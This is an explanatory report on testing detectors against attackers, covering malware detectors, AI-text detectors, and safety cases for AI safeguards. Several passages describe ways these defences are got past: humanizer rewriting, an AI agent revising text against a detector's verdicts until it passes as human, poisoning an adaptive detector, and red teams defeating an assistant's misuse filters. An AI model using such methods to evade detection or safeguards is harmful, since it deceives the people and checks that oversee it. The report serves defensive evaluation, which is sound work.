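Adaptation can also make a detector worse in a way that looks like robustness. *CITADEL* (2025) describes an earlier adaptive detector that labelled more and more benign apps as malware after 2017, until it missed almost no malware. Attackers in an evasion test would have found it very hard to beat. Operators may be slow to notice such problems because the true labels usually arrive after a significant delay, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out.

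### Sandboxes and real machines

Some malware detectors classify programs by what they do as they run. Researchers usually train and test these detectors on recordings made in a sandbox, but the detectors have to work on customers' computers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured the difference using about a million recordings that an antivirus company had made on customers' machines in 2018. The recordings covered 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

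| Training data | Test data | Standard detector | With the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% | Not applicable |
| Sandbox | Real machines | About 17% | About 22% |
| Real machines | Real machines | About 49% | About 52% |

Part of the gap arose because this detector saw only programs that the company's other checks could not classify. When Kaya and colleagues used a similar mix of programs in the sandbox test, the true positive rate fell from 95% to about 60%. Because the other checks had already dealt with the easy cases, the 17% doesn't mean that the company's whole product missed 83% of malware.

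The rest of the gap came largely from differences in behaviour. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops almost immediately, so the detectors learned to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware. On a real machine the malware keeps running, so that sign disappears. The malware's author tried to evade the sandbox but didn't need to know anything about the detector. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, describes this as an advantage attackers gain without deliberately altering the model's inputs.

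The exact percentages are uncertain. The test on real machines had only about 400 malicious programs, and the researchers used the test data to choose the best versions of each detector, which probably raised the scores. The recordings are also from 2018. But a drop from 95% to 17% is far too large for these limitations to explain.

The result also shows a problem with the first step of the earlier check on altered files, which sets aside malicious attachments that do nothing harmful in the sandbox. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware evades sandboxes, so this step could remove a large and unusual part of the test set. The tester should report how many files are removed and at least check whether the detector flags the unaltered versions.

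### Detectors of machine-written text

Tests of software that identifies text written by language models have also produced very different results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels and résumés. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still detect machine-written text well. It also withstood StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites machine-written text to disguise it. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, were more vulnerable to StealthGPT.

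In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested newer versions of all three. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Epoch AI used 495 human passages from before the release of ChatGPT and two kinds of machine-written text. Language models wrote the first kind from simple instructions and the second by imitating a particular author's style from five sample passages.

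| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Plain machine-written text missed | At most 0.7% | At most 0.7% | At most 0.7% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors missed an average of 13% of the 297 imitations. They missed only 1% to 5% of the fiction, so the overall average understates the problem for someone who checks scientific papers. The estimates for smaller groups are rough. Pangram missed 48% of one model's scientific passages, but that group contained only 33 passages if Epoch AI divided the 297 evenly.

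The 13% doesn't measure how well the detectors resist a determined attacker, because nobody in this test revised the text in response to the detectors' verdicts, and people may ask for a particular style without meaning to deceive anyone. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) came closer to measuring that. An AI agent saw the detector's verdicts and kept revising its instructions for rewriting scientific abstracts until the results passed as human. Pangram caught 96% of plain machine-written abstracts but only 27% of the disguised ones.

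Ren and colleagues found a similar drop in text that no one had tried to disguise. When the language model GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34% of its abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written. An update in May improved detection considerably. Pangram's developers had reported catching 99.5% of the new model's text. Ren and colleagues could not establish why the results differed, but suggest text length and unfamiliar instructions as possible reasons.

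Human writing also changes. A detector that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged about 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020. Developers now have trouble correcting for this because they can't be sure recent text was written without AI. Missed AI text is also hard to count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could estimate how often detectors falsely flagged essays, but not how many AI-written essays they missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

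A change of language can be worse than any of this. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available detector wrongly flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) cites a 2023 result in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers, but adds that this figure may not apply to current detectors.

A robustness test can also mislead if it alters only the machine-written text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), researchers made the same changes to human text, using thresholds that normally flagged 1% of it. After they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 62% of human documents and another flagged 98%. A detector that reacts to the characters themselves could seem robust when only machine text is altered, even though the characters don't show who wrote the text. Whoever tests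 the attachment detector should likewise apply each kind of change to benign files and check how many the detector then flags.

### Detectors that keep learning

Ren and colleagues propose letting the detector adapt to the unlabelled texts that people submit.

1. Collect texts that people are known to have written.
2. Collect a batch of recent submissions from unknown writers.
3. Train a classifier to label all the known human texts as human, but as few of the submissions as possible.

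Human submissions should resemble the known human texts, so the classifier has to label them as human too. Disguised machine-written texts tend to share patterns of their own, which the classifier can learn from the batch. No method can reliably separate the two kinds of writing if they become too similar. With equal numbers of each, accuracy can't exceed (1 + D)/2, where D measures the difference between the two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If D is 0.8, the limit is 90%.

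The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text, compared with Pangram's 27%. But Pangram classified whole abstracts, while the adaptive detector classified single sentences, and the two detectors may have had very different false positive rates. After three rounds of attack, the adaptive detector caught 99% of machine-written sentences, and its average accuracy across human and machine-written sentences was 94.4%, so it must have mislabelled about 10% of the human sentences. That false positive rate is 20 times the strict limit that Jabarian and Imas used, whereas Pangram's figures imply almost no false positives.

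The comparison with an ordinary detector of the same design is fairer. After the same three rounds, that detector caught only 49.2% of machine-written sentences, although its developers had retrained it on the earlier disguises. Its average accuracy of 69.3% implies a false positive rate about the same as the adaptive detector's.

Adaptation also gives outsiders some influence over what the detector learns, which makes poisoning possible. Ren and colleagues' attacker developed each disguise against a detector whose batch stayed fixed, and the detector then adapted to a new batch containing the disguised text. This tests whether adaptation can catch a new disguise, but not whether someone could submit texts to steer the adaptation.

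The training method suggests two ways to attack the detector. Someone could submit many human texts of a kind missing from the known set, such as essays by people writing in a second language. Training rewards the classifier for labelling those submissions as machine-written, so innocent writers with a similar style might face false accusations. This could happen even without an attacker if the known set were too narrow. An attacker could also disguise each machine-written text differently, so that the batch contained no common pattern to learn. Ren and colleagues found that the detector could adapt using a fairly small amount of machine-written text, which would make this second attack harder, but they did not measure how well either attack would work.

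The attachment detector's threat model assumes that attackers can't tamper with the training data. If the detector learned from incoming email, anyone with an email account could do so. The tester would then have to let the attacker send files while the detector was still learning, and afterward measure both the malware it missed and the legitimate attachments it flagged.

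## What a trustworthy detector needs to show

Someone deciding whether to install the attachment detector needs to know what its test results mean for their intended use, and what could make that conclusion wrong. An assurance case is a written argument that explains both. Engineers often call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that the attachment detector stops at least half of malicious files even when attackers know its design. The evidence is a white-box attack in which testers modified 1,000 malicious files to evade the detector, and it still flagged 600. The argument is that these files resemble the malware in real email, and that real attackers will do no better than the testers.

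A good case also lists its defeaters, the findings that would undermine it. If a new attack got 700 of the files past the detector, the claim would be false. If the original attack had a programming error, the claim might still be true but would have no evidence behind it. If the files all came from one malware family, the result could be correct but weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real email. Listing the defeaters in advance helps the operator know what to watch for and makes it harder for a vendor to explain away bad results.

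A claim that depends on many assumptions all being true is weaker than it looks. With seven independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 70%.

### A published example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include input and output filters, identity checks and account bans. The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold set in advance.

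The developer first pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how many harmful requests each member has fulfilled after a given amount of time. A model then converts this effort into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and could use Q answers a day. Without safeguards this takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

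chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

For example, 100 requests at five a day take 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that evasion adds 30 days, a novice who would have had a 10% chance of success after 20 days now needs 50 days to have the same chance. Suppose people make ten attempts a year, all lasting at least 20 days but only one lasting 50. If nobody can succeed before getting all the answers, and continuing afterwards doesn't help, the expected number of successes falls from 1 a year to 0.1. The developer multiplies the new number by the expected damage per success and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

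The red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer promises to fix any serious weakness, or restrict access, within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary and the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

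Some of the case relies on judgement rather than measurement. Its only evidence that the test requests are representative and that the risk model errs on the side of caution is "expert assessment". An outsider can repeat the red team's attacks but can't check those judgements in the same way.

### Can a detector earn trust as a cipher does?

Cryptographers also build systems that people are trying to break, and they trust some of their ciphers almost completely. They publish the design and keep only a key secret. They also define exactly what it means for a scheme to be secure. In one common definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if the attacker cannot identify the encrypted message noticeably more often than by guessing. For some schemes, cryptographers have a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could solve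 a mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, that experts have failed to solve efficiently. The widely used cipher AES has no such proof, and cryptographers trust it because public attempts to break it have failed for more than two decades.

A learned detector can't match this record because nobody has an exact definition of a malicious file. The properties researchers can define exactly, such as resistance to changes of up to 128 bytes, cover only a few of the changes an attacker can make.

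A cryptographic reduction shows that a successful attack would solve a problem nobody knows how to solve. The closest equivalent for guards is Tramèr's proof, but it works against the defender, because it shows that building a strong guard would solve such a problem, since the guard would yield a robust classifier far better than any yet built.

Failed attacks are also weaker evidence for a detector than for a cipher. AES has stayed the same since its adoption in 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence for the same cipher. If the attachment detector is retrained every month, a year of failed attacks is spread over twelve different models. Evidence can still build up about a method of defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards agency NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), names three methods that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised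 smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy and take extra computing time.

Publishing the design is also riskier for a detector than for a cipher. An attacker who knows how AES works still has to find the key. Evtimov and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights allows strictly stronger attacks, because the attacker can compute gradients instead of estimating them from queries. They found that designers of machine learning systems preferred to rely on obscurity, and they call for research on systems that stay secure after the model becomes public.

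The comparison with ciphers is too strict in one respect, because a detector can be useful without being as reliable. A cipher that revealed one message in twenty would be useless, but a detector that misses one malicious file in twenty can still prevent most infections. How reliable a detector has to be depends on what other defenses could stop a missed file from causing harm.

### What official guidance asks for

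Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and that tests measure robustness together with accuracy and other properties, because improving one can worsen another. An evaluator can check whether a vendor has done both. Their report is voluntary guidance, and they don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

They accept that many defences have no provable guarantee, but they think adversarial testing is still worthwhile because it can make an attack more difficult than would-be attackers are willing or able to attempt. Organisations that trust a model with high-stakes decisions may need other measures too. For language models, they suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it.

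The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers of advanced AI:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, with third parties either producing it or assessing it.
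4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasons with outsiders for criticism.

The steps would work equally well for the attachment detector. The first step can produce a claim that one successful attack would refute but no number of failed attacks would confirm. The institute's example is a requirement that safeguards stop users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. If the claim instead sets a limit on how often attacks succeed, or a minimum effort they must require, testers can measure whether it holds. The last step is a judgement, and the principles set no pass mark.

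Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples.

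A tester can check a declared accuracy figure by measuring it again, but can't check whether a level is "appropriate" until someone supplies a number. The article leaves this to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage others to develop. The article also uses "robustness" differently from researchers. It discusses robustness in connection with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a provider could produce a valid robustness report in the article's sense without testing any attacks.

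The *Article 15* page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has a compliance checklist that includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A provider could answer yes after a weak test, or after a test that the system failed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte et al., finds shortcomings in Article 15 itself.

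The duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the standards will explain how providers can comply. An ordinary office email filter does not obviously fall into any of these categories, so Article 15 may never apply to the attachment detector.

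### How much evidence each use needs

A detector can sort cases for a person to review, serve as one of several defences against an attacker, or be the only defence.

When a detector ranks cases for review, the main questions are how many of the top-ranked cases are real and whether the reviewers can keep up. Suppose analysts can inspect 300 attachments a day, and 100 of the day's attachments are malicious. The most useful number is how many of those 100 are among the 300 highest scores. If the analysts eventually read everything, evading the detector only delays discovery. But if the mail system delivers whatever they don't reach, the detector is a barrier for those files and needs the same evidence as any other barrier.

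The same applies to detectors of machine-written text, where the harm comes from false alarms. A university might use flags to choose which students' drafts to review. If it instead punishes students on the flag alone, innocent students are protected only by the detector's accuracy. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a detector would wrongly flag about 50 of 10,000 honest essays.

A detector that serves as one layer of a defense has to stop attacks that the other layers miss, without raising too many false alarms. It doesn't need a very high detection rate under attack. The tester needs to attack all the layers together, because one trick may defeat several of them.

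If the detector is the only barrier, an attacker may need to succeed only once, so the evidence has to show that even the best attack almost never works, whatever changes the attacker makes. Such a barrier attracts persistent attackers. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

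### Who tests, and what they receive

Developers have repeatedly tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak, often without realising it. Evtimov and colleagues cite a long-standing principle of computer security that a system's designers should not be its only evaluators. The US digital rights organisation CDT (2025) adds that independent experts have less at stake in the outcome than employees do. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team earns large sums for getting past the safeguards and owns no shares in the company.

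Outside testers need the detector's weights, the software that extracts its features, its threshold and a description of every defence. Without these they can still find ways past the detector, but if they fail, that is little evidence that an attacker who has them would fail too. CDT acknowledges that developers may hesitate to share sensitive details of a model's design, but supports NIST's draft advice to give them to red teams. A vendor can give the model to a few testers under contract instead of publishing it. This avoids handing gradients to every attacker, but fewer people will look for flaws, and the operator has to trust the vendor's choice of testers.

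Suppose the attachment detector normally detects 950 of the 1,000 malicious files in the test set. Its developer modifies 240 of those 950 so that they evade detection and still work, which reduces the true positive rate under attack to 71%. An outside team then receives the model, spends two months on it, and finds working evasions for another 110 files. This reduces the rate to 60%, which is the figure the assurance case should use.

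### The model or the whole system

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated too much on securing the model in isolation. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM software library either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more robust. In a real system, an attacker first has to learn about the model and get access to it, and other defences can interfere at each stage. For any published attack, Eykholt and colleagues would ask what the attacker needs beforehand, whether having it would reveal a more serious security problem, and whether a standard remedy already exists.

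Evtimov and colleagues also favour looking at the whole system, partly because the connections between models create their own weaknesses. In systems they studied, one model failed to stop an invalid input, so later models processed data they were never meant to handle. The attack on Gmail's file-type model similarly sent malware to the wrong scanner, so it didn't have to fool the right one. Certifying each model separately would miss such problems.

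But a test of the whole system can make a useless model look effective. A setup that included the PromptGuard filter blocked every fixed attack, but the same setup also blocked every one without the filter. The other layers may also change or be removed, and a customer may install the same detector in a system that has none of them.

A safety claim should be about the whole system in a particular use. The white-box result for the model should be included as separate evidence, because it shows the operator how much the system's safety depends on everything other than the model.

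The miss rates of separate layers can be multiplied together only if the layers' mistakes are independent. Suppose the mail system also runs each attachment in a sandbox. After the attack, the detector misses 40% of the 1,000 files, and the sandbox on its own misses 15%. If their mistakes were independent, 6% of the files would get past both, but if every file that evaded the sandbox also evaded the detector, 15% would. The tester therefore has to measure the combined miss rate. In this example, the sandbox stops 320 of the 400 files that evade the detector, so 8% of the 1,000 files get through.

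The operator can also reduce the harm from a missed file. The mail system could open attachments in a viewer without access to the network or the user's files, or convert documents to plain images. Backups allow recovery after an infection, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface.

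These measures change what the operator has to prove. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on controls against misuse from those based on a model's inability to cause the harm. The operator of an isolated viewer can make the second kind of case, that a malicious file can do little harm even if every detector misses it.

### Finding missed attacks and repairing the detector

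An operator can count the attacks a detector flags but can't directly count those it misses. Suppose the mail system handles a million attachments a day, of which 100 are malicious, and attackers succeed as often as the outside testers did. About eight malicious files a day would then reach users. An analyst who inspected 1,000 delivered attachments at random each day would find a malicious one about once every four months.

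The tester can find missed attacks much more efficiently by rescanning stored attachments as antivirus companies learn about new malware, and by tracing infections back to the files that caused them. To measure how well this monitoring works, the tester can put files known to evade the detector in a closed test mailbox. If the monitoring finds 27 of 30, its detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 73% to 98%. If it also finds 36 real missed attacks in a week, there were probably about 40, provided the test files are as easy to find as the real ones.

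How quickly the operator notices and blocks an attack matters as well as coverage. Suppose someone publishes a trick that gets any file past the detector. The sandbox still stops 80% of the malicious files that reach it, but 20 a day get through to users. If the operator takes seven days to notice and another 36 hours to block the trick, users receive 170 malicious files. Halving the time to notice would prevent 70 of these, compared with 15 for halving the time to block.

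A month's delay may be acceptable for the slow harms in Clymer and colleagues' example, but a malicious attachment can do damage within minutes of being opened. Retraining is often slow too. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software depended on the pattern of a model's outputs, so engineers sometimes had to run old and new versions side by side, and known weaknesses could persist for a long time. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and protecting it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. For the attachment detector, engineers could add a simple rule that blocks the trick within hours, then retrain the model later.

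The operator should then test the repair against variations of the trick, since a rule that recognises one version may miss another. The operator should also repeat the tests for older tricks and false alarms, in case the repair has made the detector miss more of those tricks or raise more false alarms.

### The attachment detector's case

The table brings together the evidence for the attachment detector. All the results are invented.

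| Claim | Test | Result | What would defeat it | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It catches current malware | Malicious files newer than all the training data | Flags 950 of 1,000 | The labels came from an antivirus program that misses the same malware | After a month |
| It rarely flags legitimate files | Benign attachments from the operator's own users, with the threshold already fixed | Flags 10 of 10,000 | One group of users gets far more false alarms | After a month, or when the threshold changes |
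| It still catches at least half of malware from attackers who know its design | White-box attack by outside testers, who run each evading file to check that it works | Flags 600 of 1,000 | A better attack gets more than half past it | At the next retraining |
| That attack was a fair test | Planted examples, and comparison with a black-box attack | Finds 97% of planted examples; the black-box attack adds no evasions | A simpler attack succeeds where this one failed | At the next retraining |
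| The sandbox stops most of what the detector misses | Send the 400 evading files through the sandbox | Stops 320 | One change gets files past both | When either layer changes |
| Monitoring finds missed attacks | Evading files in a closed test mailbox | Finds 27 of 30, after a median of seven days | Real evasions are harder to find than the test files | After six months |
| The operator can block a known trick quickly | Unannounced drill | 36 hours | A small variation still works | After six months, or when key staff leave |

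The first claim to test is that adding the detector to the sandbox is worthwhile. With the sandbox alone, 150 of the 1,000 altered files reach users, and with both layers, 80 do. At 100 malicious files a day, the detector stops seven that would otherwise have got through and flags about 1,000 legitimate attachments. If each false alarm takes five minutes to sort out, that is 83 hours of work a day, or about 12 hours for each malicious file stopped. A serious infection usually costs far more than 12 hours of staff time, so the evidence justifies using the detector as a layer, as long as the system quarantines flagged files and lets people retrieve them. If most of the malware were only a nuisance, the same results might not justify using it.

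This conclusion would still hold if a new attack got another 200 files past the detector and the sandbox missed the same share of them as it does of all the files the detector now catches. About 103 files would then reach users, which is still fewer than 150. But if the new attack got every file past the detector, the detector would give no added protection against such attackers and would still raise false alarms.

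The same table does not support using the detector as the only barrier. An attacker who knows its design can get 40% of malicious files past it. For five different malicious files drawn at random, the chance that at least one has a version that gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The other rows don't help, because monitoring and repair begin only after a file has reached someone. A certificate doesn't help either, because none covers an attacker who may rewrite the whole file.

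Even with the sandbox, the chance that at least one of five files does harm is about 34%, which is too high if one infection could shut down a hospital. Suppose the operator also opens attachments in an isolated viewer, and only 2% of the files that get past both layers can escape from it. The chance that a given file does harm then falls from 8% to 0.16%, and the chance for five files falls to about 0.8%. Without the viewer, the detector would have to miss only 0.8% of files under attack, instead of 40%, to reduce the risk as much. The case for trusting the whole system would then depend mainly on the 2% estimate, so the operator should have specialists in escaping from isolated viewers test it.
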